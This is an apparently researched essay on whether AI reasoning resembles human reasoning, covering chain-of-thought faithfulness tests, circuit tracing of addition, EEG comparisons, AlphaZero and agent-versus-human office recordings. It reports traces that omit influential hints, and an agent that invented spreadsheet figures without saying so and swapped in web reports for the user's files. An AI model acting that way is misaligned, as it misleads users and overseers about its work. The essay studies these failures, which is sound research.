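Researchers can't easily observe a model's computation, so they usually test whether its written reasoning is faithful to that computation by looking for inconsistencies in its behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one sign of unfaithfulness, which is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. For example, it might say "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter.

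In another test, a researcher asks a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when it sees the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher can check whether the trace mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yanda Chen and colleagues that reasoning models often acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. This is strong evidence that traces can leave out something important, but it doesn't show that the steps they include are false.

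*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that an earlier study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. However, that study used only one kind of hint, which tested whether models go along with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found that reasoning models were generally more faithful, though not entirely faithful.

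### Changing a step to see what happens

Researchers can also alter the trace. Suppose a model is adding the numbers from 1 to 100 and has written the running totals 1, 3, 6 and 10. A researcher changes the 10 to 12, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. If the model ends with 5,052, it used the altered total. If it gets 5,050, it either corrected the mistake or didn't depend on that step.

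*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested models on tasks that included sums of two, four, eight or sixteen numbers. Signs that a model had settled on an answer before writing its reasoning were more common on easier tasks and in larger models.

Jia and Mu tested three small models on questions that each model had already answered correctly. The questions covered school maths, general knowledge and a set of harder reasoning tasks. The table shows how often an altered step led to a wrong answer.

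| Model | School maths | General knowledge | Harder reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma made more errors on harder problems with both main kinds of alteration, but the increase was much larger with changes to numbers or arithmetic signs. When Jia and Mu made these changes in Gemma's traces, its error rate was 3.9% on the school maths problems and 64.5% on a set of harder arithmetic problems. When they inserted misleading statements, the rates were 6.5% and 18.6%. The DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason from a larger reasoning model, was much less likely to follow a mistake, and its errors did not rise steadily with difficulty.

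The figures for the harder tasks are probably too high, because the scoring sometimes counted a correct answer as wrong. In a random sample of Gemma's answers that two people checked, the error rates were 0% for school maths, 15% for general knowledge and 24% for harder reasoning. The rates still rose with difficulty, but by less. All three models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, so the rates may be quite different in today's leading models.

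Jia and Mu point out that they tested only whether the written steps affect the answer, not whether they reflect the computation inside the model. A step can accurately describe the computation without affecting the answer, just as someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 would ignore a note that said 54. People probably also rely more on their notes when a problem is hard. So a model that ignores an altered step on an easy problem isn't necessarily solving it in an inhuman way, but its written steps are weak evidence of how it got the answer.

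### People misreport their reasoning too

Holding models to a standard that people don't meet would be unfair. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People can fail to notice what influenced them, or notice it without realising it had any effect. Someone choosing among identical pairs of socks might take the last pair because it is last, then say it felt softest. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour with theories about what would plausibly cause it. A model that follows a hint and then gives some other reason does something similar.

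The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a more limited use of verbal reports. They argued that reports are most reliable when people voice the thoughts they are already attending to as they work. Reports are less reliable when people have to explain their reasons or reconstruct their thoughts afterwards, and people can't report steps so well practised that they never attend to them. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of how polarised psychologists were about introspection. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work.

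The two positions are largely compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of report. By Ericsson and Simon's standard, Kargupta and colleagues' think-aloud transcripts are better evidence than the rules in the ConceptARC study, which people had to formulate as explanations. But even good transcripts leave out automatic steps. For example, a person skilled at addition may carry a digit without mentioning it. Kargupta and colleagues say such omissions may be one reason why most elements were less common in people.

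Models' traces raise a further problem that people's transcripts don't. Models learn from text that includes many human explanations, worked solutions and corrections, so they can produce phrases such as "let me check that" whatever process leads to the answer. In a possible sign of this, Kargupta and colleagues found that people's transcripts scored 77% higher for logical coherence when the answer was right than when it was wrong, whereas models' traces were almost equally coherent either way. The researchers suggest that models may write consistent text by default, even when the reasoning behind it fails. If so, a human-sounding trace is only weak evidence that the model used a human-like process.

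Psychologists have dealt with unreliable reports by checking them against a separate record of what the person did. In the maze experiment, eye movements supported the strategy the researchers had inferred from people's choices. Kargupta and colleagues propose a similar check for the elements in a model's trace. For example, researchers could change the result of a checking step and see whether the answer changes accordingly. They can also compare a trace, or a model's description of how it did a sum, with measurements taken inside the model.

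## Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can record all the activity inside an open language model while it works on a problem. Some compare these recordings with recordings from people's brains to see whether the model and the brain represent the same items in similar ways. Others trace how the model gets from a question to its answer, which is harder but gives better evidence about its steps.

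### Do models and brains group things alike?

One layer of a language model has thousands of units, while a recording of brain activity may come from 64 electrodes, so researchers can't match units to electrodes one by one. *Representational similarity analysis* instead compares relationships between items. A researcher measures how differently a person's brain responds to each pair of items, does the same for the model, and then correlates the two sets of differences. One common measure of difference is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity.

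Suppose the items are a dog, a wolf and a piano. The table shows invented dissimilarities, ranked from smallest to largest.

| Pair | Person | Rank | Model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Dog and piano | 0.8 | 2 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Wolf and piano | 0.9 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |

If *n* is the number of pairs, the rank correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [*n* × (*n*² − 1)]

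The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 24, or 0.5. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the dissimilarities themselves, is 0.96, because the person and the model both put the dog and the wolf close together and the piano far from both. Neither figure means much with only three pairs. Half of all possible rankings, for example, would give a rank correlation of 0.5 or more.

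*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 people with eight open models. The people saw rows of eight icons in patterns such as ABBACDDC, where each letter stands for a different picture, and chose the missing last icon from four options. The models did the same task with words instead of pictures. The comparison was based on eight items, which make 28 pairs.

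The researchers recorded electrical activity from people's scalps (EEG) and tracked their eye movements. They averaged the activity in the 600 milliseconds after a person's gaze settled on each icon, and calculated how much it differed between each pair of patterns. For each model, they chose the layer that best separated the eight patterns, without looking at the EEG data.

At the front of the head, the Pearson correlation between the people's dissimilarities and a model's was 0.61 on average. The researchers reassigned the eight pattern labels in the human data in all 40,320 possible ways, and about 1% of the reassignments gave a match at least as good. The correlation was much lower for brain activity around the moment of answering (0.16) and before the task began (0.02).

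The correlation of 0.61 is with the average of 24 people. When the researchers compared the models with one person at a time, the correlation averaged only 0.19. But people didn't resemble one another much more closely. Each person's dissimilarities correlated with those of the rest of the group at an average of 0.24.

All eight models' representations resembled the brain recordings to some extent, but their accuracy varied widely. Correlations with the recordings, averaged over five regions of the head, ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. The three largest models got between 75% and 82% of the answers right, close to people's 83%. The reported figures imply that the other five averaged less than 20%, which is worse than guessing, although one of them, Phi-4, got 32%. Some of them may have failed to answer in the required form. The two most accurate models were not the closest to the brain recordings.

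The match may also simply reflect how many different icons each pattern contains. AAABAAAB contains two and ABCDEEDC contains five, so a solver that only counted different icons would separate some of the patterns. Pinier and colleagues could not rule this out. People also looked at the icons for different lengths of time in different patterns, which may have affected the EEG. The researchers conclude that the models and people share some representational structure, but not that they reason by the same mechanism.

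### Fitting a model to brain scans

Researchers can also use regression to predict brain activity from a model's internal activity. They weight each part of the model's activity to best reproduce one set of brain recordings, then test the predictions on recordings they held back.

A model's activity can predict a brain region's activity even if the two group items differently. If one unit out of a thousand closely follows the region's activity and the other 999 do something unrelated, a regression could give that unit a large weight and predict the region well. Representational similarity analysis would normally count all thousand units equally, so it would show little resemblance.

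Centaur, the language model trained on human choices, predicted brain activity better than Llama, the model it was built from. *Centaur*, an early version of the paper that introduced the model, describes two tests. In one, 94 people each made 300 choices in a brain scanner while playing a version of the two-rocket treasure game, with magic carpets or abstract symbols in place of the rockets. To predict the scans from each model's activity, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each person and brain region, using two blocks of scans to choose the weights and a third to test them. Centaur's predictions were consistently better than Llama's.

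The other test used scans of five people reading a thousand six-word sentences. Centaur's advantage here was tiny, a 0.007 increase in the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013).

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) attributes these fits to the structure of the task, which any system that does the task has to represent somehow. In Marr's terms, the fits would then be evidence about what the brain and the model compute, not about the algorithms they use. The paper also asks whether Centaur fits the brain better than Llama only because it predicts people's choices better. Brain activity is bound to differ depending on which carpet a person chooses, so a model that can predict the choice has an advantage in predicting the activity.

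The two ways of adding numbers show how this could happen. Suppose we scan two people while they add lists of 10, 12 and 100 numbers, one by keeping a running total and the other by forming pairs. The longest list takes both of them much more work, so each may show similar activity for the lists of 10 and 12 and very different activity for the list of 100. Their brains would then match well on either kind of analysis, although they used different methods.

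One of Binz and colleagues' results supports the objection. A traditional cognitive model meant to describe how people play the game predicted brain activity much less well than Centaur did. They attribute this to how expressive Centaur's representations are. If they are right, a model may fit brain activity well partly because it provides many different signals for the regression to use, whether or not it solves the problem as people do.

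The sentence-reading test partly answers Orr and colleagues. Participants made no choices while reading, so Centaur can't have gained an advantage by predicting their choices. But an improvement of 0.007 is weak evidence. A better test would compare models that play the game equally well but use different strategies. If a model that plans with a map of the game fits people's brain activity better than one that just repeats successful choices, shared task structure would not easily explain the difference.

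A solver may not use every representation we find in it. Pinier and colleagues cite a further problem with language studies, where simple properties such as sentence length can inflate the apparent match between a model and a brain.

### A circle of months that does not do the sum

To work out which month comes six months after August, some people picture the months in a circle and look at the opposite side. Language models also represent months in a circle, with December next to January, so an analysis of similarities between months could find a close match between a model and such a person.

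Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, uses ordinary addition to work out which month comes six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not move around a circle of months, as one might guess.

They established this by copying activity between questions. They identified the part of the model's activity that carried the result of a calculation, then copied it from a run on "6 + 8 =" into a run on an unrelated question about months. If the model finds a month by first adding numbers, it should now answer "February", and it did so about as often as it normally answered month questions correctly. When they copied activity in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer "14". Sometimes it answered "114",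 perhaps because calculations with months never require keeping track of hundreds.

The model still arranged the months in a circle, but at the point where the answer forms, the circle appeared only after the model had combined the two numbers. Feucht and colleagues did not compare Llama with people, but their result shows how comparing representations could mislead. A model and a person could arrange the months in the same circle even if only the person used the circle to find the answer.

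Copying activity between questions can also show where a mistake comes from. Llama often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. The correct sum is 30, which stands for June. In 63% of the tests on month questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, copying its activity into an ordinary sum produced the correct total. So Llama had often added correctly but converted the total to the wrong month. A person counting forward month by month might lose count but would not make this kind of mistake.

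### Tracing how a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic used a more general method, called *circuit tracing*, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes their findings, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so its role is hard to identify. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model. It contains up to 30 million *features*, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. For a given question, they can graph which features increased or reduced the activity of others, leaving out connections that made little difference.

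The graph for 36 + 59 showed two main routes to the answer. One estimated the total at about 92. The other used only the last digits, and something like a memorised table, to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results and answered "95", the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its response described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They found no sign of these steps in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that its explanations come from text in which people describe their own methods.

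The model gave this explanation after it had answered, so the explanation is closer to the mistaken ones that Nisbett and Wilson described in people than to a reasoning trace. The model also had to answer in one word. If it had written out each step of a long sum, it could have used the digits it had already written to calculate the rest, and its method might have been more like the one it described.

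In outline, the method the model used isn't especially strange. Many people have also memorised the sums of single digits, as Lindsey and colleagues point out. Someone could also estimate a total and then use the last digits to correct it. But the model's method differs from the usual written one, in which the carried 1 connects the last digits to the tens.

The way the network is built partly explains why it uses a table. Each feature adds up the signals it receives from the two numbers and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose we want a feature that detects when two numbers add up to 5. It has to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. But those two sums contain the same four numbers as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the signals for both pairs of sums have the same total:

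signal(1 + 4) + signal(2 + 3) = signal(1 + 3) + signal(2 + 4)

If both signals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, and the feature will mistakenly respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore can't recognise a total in a single step, and needs intermediate features such as those in the table. This illustrates what Pylyshyn meant by functional architecture, because the operations a system can directly carry out limit the algorithms it can use.

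### Testing the proposed steps

A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the original model, which might work differently. To test it, the researchers change the activity of some features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

They did this first with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin, although a more direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain if it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

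For 36 + 59, suppressing the features that represented the final 6 disrupted the route for the last digit but left the estimate of the total mostly intact. The model answered "98", which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Suppressing the features for rough size instead left the route for the last digit largely unaffected. The two routes therefore seem to work fairly independently.

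The model's exact answers were harder to predict. The 8 in "98" would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 is 18. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have made the model add 6 to itself and answer "92", but it answered "91". Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

The researchers found that the model also used the same table entry in text that contains no explicit sum. The entry helped the model predict the year of publication in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This makes it much less likely that the model had just memorised a few sums in a familiar format.

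Some of the other processes they found resemble human ones more closely. When Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" were often active before the line began, and changing them affected how the line ended. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. This is a real but fairly broad similarity to a poet who starts with the rhyme, since Haiku could have written each line one word at a time and looked for a rhyme at the end.

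### What circuit tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs show only a small part of what the model was doing. The cases therefore don't establish that Haiku usually plans ahead or reasons in steps.

Part of the problem is that the substitute is not an exact copy. In Haiku, the largest version reproduced the activity it was trained to imitate with an average error of about 22%. In a smaller test model, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions, a substitute running on its own predicted the same next word as the original only half the time. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they add a correction that makes the substitute match the original, but they can't interpret the correction.

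The method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to use. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph showed that the model chose option B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year. For questions like this, tracing can miss the step we want to compare with people's.

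Experiments that change a model's internal activity also provide limited evidence. If suppressing a feature changes the answer, the feature probably matters, but other things may matter too. If the answer stays the same, another pathway may have compensated. Large changes can also push a model into states it would never reach by itself. Feucht and colleagues had to make some signals ten times stronger than normal to steer Llama towards another month, and they take this as a sign that those signals alone may not fully control the answer.

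### Later work on addition

The idea that language models add by combining partial results has held up well in other models, but the partial results aren't always a rough size and a last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add two numbers by rotating positions on it, much as one adds hours on a clock.

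Feucht and colleagues found related circles in Llama. Each circle represents the remainder after dividing a number by 2, 5, 10 or some other value. To add 6 and 8, the model works on several circles at once:

- On the circle for 2, it adds 0 and 0 to get 0, so the total is even.
- On the circle for 5, it adds 1 and 3 to get 4.
- On the circle for 10, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which leaves 4, so the total ends in 4.
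- On the circle for 100, it gets a position near 14.

The circle for 100 could in principle determine the answer alone, but Goodfire, one of the organisations behind the study, explains in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that large circles seem to be imprecise because neighbouring numbers are very close together on them. The smaller circles would then help the model choose between 13, 14 and 15. This fits the Haiku findings quite well, since a position on the largest circle gives a rough size and a position on the circle for 10 gives the last digit.

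In one layer of Llama, 28 units did most of the computation for sums. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, the model's accuracy on sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead switched off all the other units of the same type in that layer, accuracy fell only to 86%. The same 28 units also helped with months, days of the week and times of day.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general circuit like this gives us reason to trust the model on sums it has never seen, as long as it keeps using the circuit. A list of correct answers alone would give us less reason to trust it. But the final result can be wrong even when this step is reliable, because Llama can have the right total and still name the wrong month.

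Models write numbers from left to right, so when adding they have to produce the first digit before the digits that might carry into it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that in longer sums, models predict the carry by looking ahead only one digit, a shortcut that people adding on paper don't need.

This shortcut can fail on a sum such as 147 + 255, which is 402. The hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the first digit is 3 unless the units produce a carry. The units add up to 12, which makes the tens 10 and the first digit 4. Looking only at the tens therefore isn't enough to determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4. With more than two numbers, carries can be larger and such uncertain cases are more common. Baeumel and colleagues use the shortcut to explain why models do fairly well with two numbers but badly with several. *The Shape of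 Addition* (2026) similarly reports that errors are common when a model's internal activity lies between the regions for two different digits.

This makes it hard to compare methods by their errors. If a model guesses 3 for the first digit of 147 + 255 and gets the rest right, it answers 302. A person working from right to left gets the same answer if they work out the last carry but forget to add it, whereas the model had to guess the first digit before working out the carry. To tell the two methods apart, we would need to look inside the model or choose sums on which they fail differently.

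### Teaching grandmasters how AlphaZero plays

Tracing can show that a model uses unfamiliar steps, but people may still be able to learn them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this in chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games.

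The researchers looked for concepts that guided AlphaZero's plans. When choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and rates some higher than others. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that were consistently stronger along a higher-rated continuation than along a lower-rated one, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

The researchers then checked whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions involving the concept. They trained this version on examples and tested it on new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because those concepts did not distinguish AlphaZero's games from human games well enough.

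Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve a set of chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

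Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three, and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only lasting difference was the position of that pawn, which weakened the defence around the opponent's king. This allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen later for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. People know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they seldom combine them like this.

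The experiment was very small, and the grandmasters may have improved for other reasons. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions could have prompted the grandmasters to look for surprising moves in general. The researchers also trained the weaker version of AlphaZero on random positions for comparison, and it learned less from them. The experiment with the grandmasters had no such comparison, so we don't know how much of their improvement came from learning the particular concepts.

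It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's steps or only how to find its moves. They studied the moves but never saw the internal patterns used to choose the puzzles. A grandmaster might find a bishop move by thinking about the king's safety, while AlphaZero finds the same move by comparing thousands of continuations. The grandmasters' improvement is evidence that people can learn to play more like AlphaZero, but we would need other evidence, such as their spoken reasoning during the puzzles, to tell how similar their thinking became.

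AlphaZero's network does have some overlap with human chess knowledge, however. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activity. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, whereas language models might resemble us because they learned from our writing. The demands of chess probably led AlphaZero and humans to some of the same concepts. But as with Llama's circle of months, finding a concept in the network doesn't establish that AlphaZero uses it to choose a move.

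## Recorded office work by people and agents

An office task such as preparing a budget report may take an hour and several pieces of software. Researchers can study how people and agents do such tasks by recording what each does on screen and comparing the recordings. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared 48 recordings of people with 64 of agents across the same sixteen tasks.

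The tasks covered data analysis, software engineering, writing, design and "computation", which here means routine financial and administrative work such as matching invoices. For each task, the researchers hired three people with relevant experience through the freelancing site Upwork and let them use any software, including AI. Four agents also did every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, a scaffold designed mainly for coding, one running GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. Much stronger agents have come out since the study.

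### From clicks to steps

Each recording contains a worker's actions, such as clicks and commands, with screenshots. The researchers turned these into steps that they could compare:

- **Cutting.** Software measured how much the picture changed between screenshots and made a cut wherever the change was large, such as a switch from a browser to a code editor. This produced too many pieces, because zooming in on a page also changes the picture. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, therefore merged neighbouring pieces that belonged together. Its prompt asked whether the two screens showed the same software.
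- **Labelling.** The model wrote a short description of the goal of each step.
- **Building a hierarchy.** The model grouped small steps into larger ones and labelled those too, until it reached the whole task. For example, adjusting column widths and adding borders became part of formatting a data sheet.
- **Matching.** The model paired up steps in two recordings that did the same job, and the researchers corrected the pairs by hand.

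They then calculated two measures. The *share of steps matched* is the percentage of steps across the two recordings that have a match in the other recording. *Order preservation* is the percentage of matched steps that come in the same order in both.

Suppose a person finds a sales file, cleans the data, draws charts, makes slides and checks them, while an agent does everything except the final check. Four of the person's five steps match the agent's four, so the share matched is 8 out of 9 steps, or 89%. Order preservation is 100%, but it would be lower if the agent had made the slides before the charts.

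### The same plan with different tools

People and agents matched on 83.0% of their broad steps, and 99.8% of the matched steps came in the same order. The figure for order is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because most office tasks can be done in only a few orders. For example, a worker has to open a data file before charting its contents.

The 83.0% is the average of the figures for the five kinds of work. It is close to the 84.4% that Wang and colleagues report between people who worked without AI and only those agents that reached the end of a task. Across all pairs of people and agents, the figure was 74.6%. People matched one another on 83.5% of steps and agents matched one another on 70.2%, partly because some agents got stuck early. An agent that finishes a task therefore seems to follow much the same broad plan as a person, but many agents didn't finish.

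The resemblance mostly disappeared in the smaller steps within the matched ones. Agents matched people who used programming tools on 34.9% of these smaller steps, and people who didn't on 7.1%. For instance, one person might clean a data sheet by writing and running a short Python script, while another deletes rows in Excel. Both have cleaned the data, but only the first has worked roughly as an agent would.

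Agents wrote programs or used similar tools in 93.8% of cases. The exceptions were OpenHands runs that got stuck looking for files before the main work began. Agents used these tools even for design, where people browsed templates and moved things around on a canvas. When asked for a company's landing page, one version of OpenHands drew a picture with Python code and the other wrote a web page in HTML. ChatGPT Agent used an image generator, which the researchers also counted as a programming tool, so the category is rather broad.

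These results show that the choice of tool strongly affects the smaller steps. They don't show a deeper difference between agents and people, because Wang and colleagues don't report how well people match one another at this level. An accountant who uses Excel and one who uses Python might match each other just as badly. Still, agents matched even the people who programmed on only about a third of the smaller steps. That average depends heavily on OpenHands with GPT-4o, which matched them on 60%, while the other three agents matched them on 20% to 30%.

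Unlike the agents, people also often went back to the instructions during long tasks. The researchers suggest that people do this because they can't remember every detail or want to be sure what the next step requires. The first explanation would fit the maze experiment, in which people's strategies depended partly on their limited memory.

### People who hand the job to AI

About a quarter of the people's recordings included AI tools. People who worked without AI matched one another on 84.0% of broad steps. Most of those who used AI did so for particular steps, such as getting ideas for a logo, and they matched people working without AI on 76.8% of broad steps. Others had AI do the whole task and matched on only 40.3%.

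On this measure, the work of unaided people resembled that of agents that finished the task much more than that of people who had AI automate the work. This makes sense because someone who hands over a task spends the time writing requests, reviewing drafts and fixing errors. The AI tool may clean the data and draw the charts, but the person's recording won't show those steps. The 40.3% therefore describes supervising an AI, which is a different job from the one the unaided people did.

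People who automated the task with AI took 17.7% longer than people who worked without it, but that figure comes from only about three people. About twelve of the 48 recordings show someone using AI, and three-quarters of those people used it only for particular steps. Wang and colleagues also note that less skilled workers may be more likely to hand over a whole task.

### Worse results from similar steps

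The agents' steps matched people's, but the agents succeeded less often. On automatic checks at several points in each task, people had an average success rate of 84.6%, while the four agents scored between 34.5% and 53.0%. The paper describes the agents' rates as 32.5–49.5% lower than people's, but the gap is in percentage points, and the scores give a range of 31.6 to 50.1.

| Kind of work | Broad steps matched | People's success | Agents' average success |
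|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 90.0% | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Computation | 88.0% | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Data analysis | 84.5% | 82.3% | 52.1% |
| Writing | 80.3% | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Design | 72.1% | 91.7% | 60.6% |

Agents' steps were most like people's in engineering, where their results were worst, and least like people's in design, where they did comparatively well. With only two to four tasks of each kind, this pattern could easily be chance, and it doesn't mean that copying people makes agents worse. But agents can follow much the same steps as people and still fail. In the engineering tasks, agents often had trouble setting up software or launching servers, and "start the server" can be a step in both recordings even if only the person's server starts.

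Some failures were more worrying. In one task, the worker had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. This was trivial for people, but one agent couldn't read the bills, so it filled the spreadsheet with plausible made-up numbers without saying so. In another task, an agent had trouble reading the user's company reports, so it searched the web for reports to use instead. Wang and colleagues suspect that training may encourage agents to invent data if it rewards them for producing a file regardless of what the file contains. They give no overall rate for such behaviour.

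The researchers also gave agents the steps that a person had followed. One agent then looked at the bills one at a time, extracted the figures and completed the task correctly. In a data analysis task where Manus had got stuck finding the files, a person's steps didn't help, but Manus finished the task once a person had collected the files for it. These are single cases, but they suggest two different reasons for failure. The agent with the bills seems to have needed a better procedure, while Manus probably had a suitable procedure but couldn't carry out the step of finding the files.

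### How reliable are the labels?

The invented bills also expose a weakness in the method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that labels for an agent's steps often just repeat the user's instruction. In their example, a step was labelled as creating a script to extract data from five receipts, but the agent had made up five entries. A person who read the receipts would probably get a very similar label, so the method could count the two steps as a match.

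The researchers checked the labels, but their check might not catch this. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge whether the actions in each step fitted its stated goal, and it judged that they did for 92.8% of people's steps and 95.6% of agents'. These verdicts agreed fairly well with human judgements (a kappa of 0.64), but the test was lenient. The prompt instructed the model to answer yes if the actions attempted to make progress, or if there were no actions to assess.

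The researchers also couldn't see the actual commands used by ChatGPT Agent and Manus, which produced half of the agents' recordings, so they inferred the commands from the thoughts that these agents displayed. Like other reasoning traces, those thoughts may not have accurately described what happened.

Some of the 83.0% may therefore be due to people and agents having the same instructions. Shared instructions can't explain all of it, since people who automated the task had them too and matched unaided people on only 40.3% of steps. The researchers tested most of their figures against a chance level of 50%, and the figure for design was not significantly higher. But they don't explain why unrelated recordings should match half the time. They could have measured the chance level by trying to match recordings of different tasks.

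Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, reused most of the human recordings and identified another limitation. Earlier methods describe a recording as a single list of steps, so they can't represent a loop, such as repeating the same actions for each of five bills. Their method looks for repeated patterns and records them as loops. It recovered 74.9% of the steps in the recordings, compared with 30.3% for the best older method they tested.

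This could help with cases like the invented bills. A person opens a bill, reads it, types in the figures and moves on to the next, while an agent that makes up all the entries at once has no such loop. But Jiang and colleagues used their method to describe work and teach agents, and did not repeat the comparison between people and agents.

### Labelling without the instructions

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, whose comparison of desktop tasks was described earlier, avoided some of these problems. They also used a language model to label steps, but they didn't show it the task description, so it couldn't just repeat the instruction. It had to choose each method label, such as "open" or "edit", from a fixed list of fourteen, so two recordings of the same behaviour were less likely to get different descriptions.

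The researchers labelled thirty recordings by hand, and the model's method labels matched theirs for 79.5% of actions on average. Most of the mismatches they inspected were about where one step ended and the next began.

The agent in this study used Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), which introduced the recordings, reports that the agent completed 78% of the full set of sixty tasks. The agent ended with the same final goal as most people in 96.7% of its recordings. This result and the close match in methods described earlier suggest that the broad resemblance holds with a newer agent and stricter labels.

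The smaller steps were again quite different. When people stopped typing, they next navigated the interface 47% of the time, while the agent did so only 2% of the time and usually selected something instead. A difference in available tools can't easily explain this, because this agent used a mouse and keyboard as people did.

Agents also skipped things that people did along the way, such as looking for help or closing extra windows. Because there were eight sighted people and one agent, the number of goals per recording is a fairer measure than the total, which was 86 different goals for the people and 45 for the agent. People averaged about 1.5 goals per recording, and a second version of the agent, which had to use a screen reader, averaged 1.17.

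The study included eight blind people, a comparison group that Wang and colleagues' study lacks. They used only the keyboard and a screen reader, while more than half of sighted people's actions were pointing and clicking. Yet the two groups' methods had a similarity of 72.5 out of 100, about the same as among the blind people (71.4). People with different tools can therefore take very different individual actions but use much the same method. Unless we know how much people with different tools differ, a poor match in individual actions is weak evidence that an agent is not human-like.

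The agent with the screen reader closely resembled blind people in its single actions, with a similarity score of 88.7, compared with 93.8 among the blind people themselves. But this was mostly because both used only keys. The agent used 102 different keys and shortcuts, while the blind people used 225. People also muted the screen reader's speech about three times in every hundred actions, but the agent almost never did, presumably because the speech doesn't distract a model.

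### Do agents take fewer steps?

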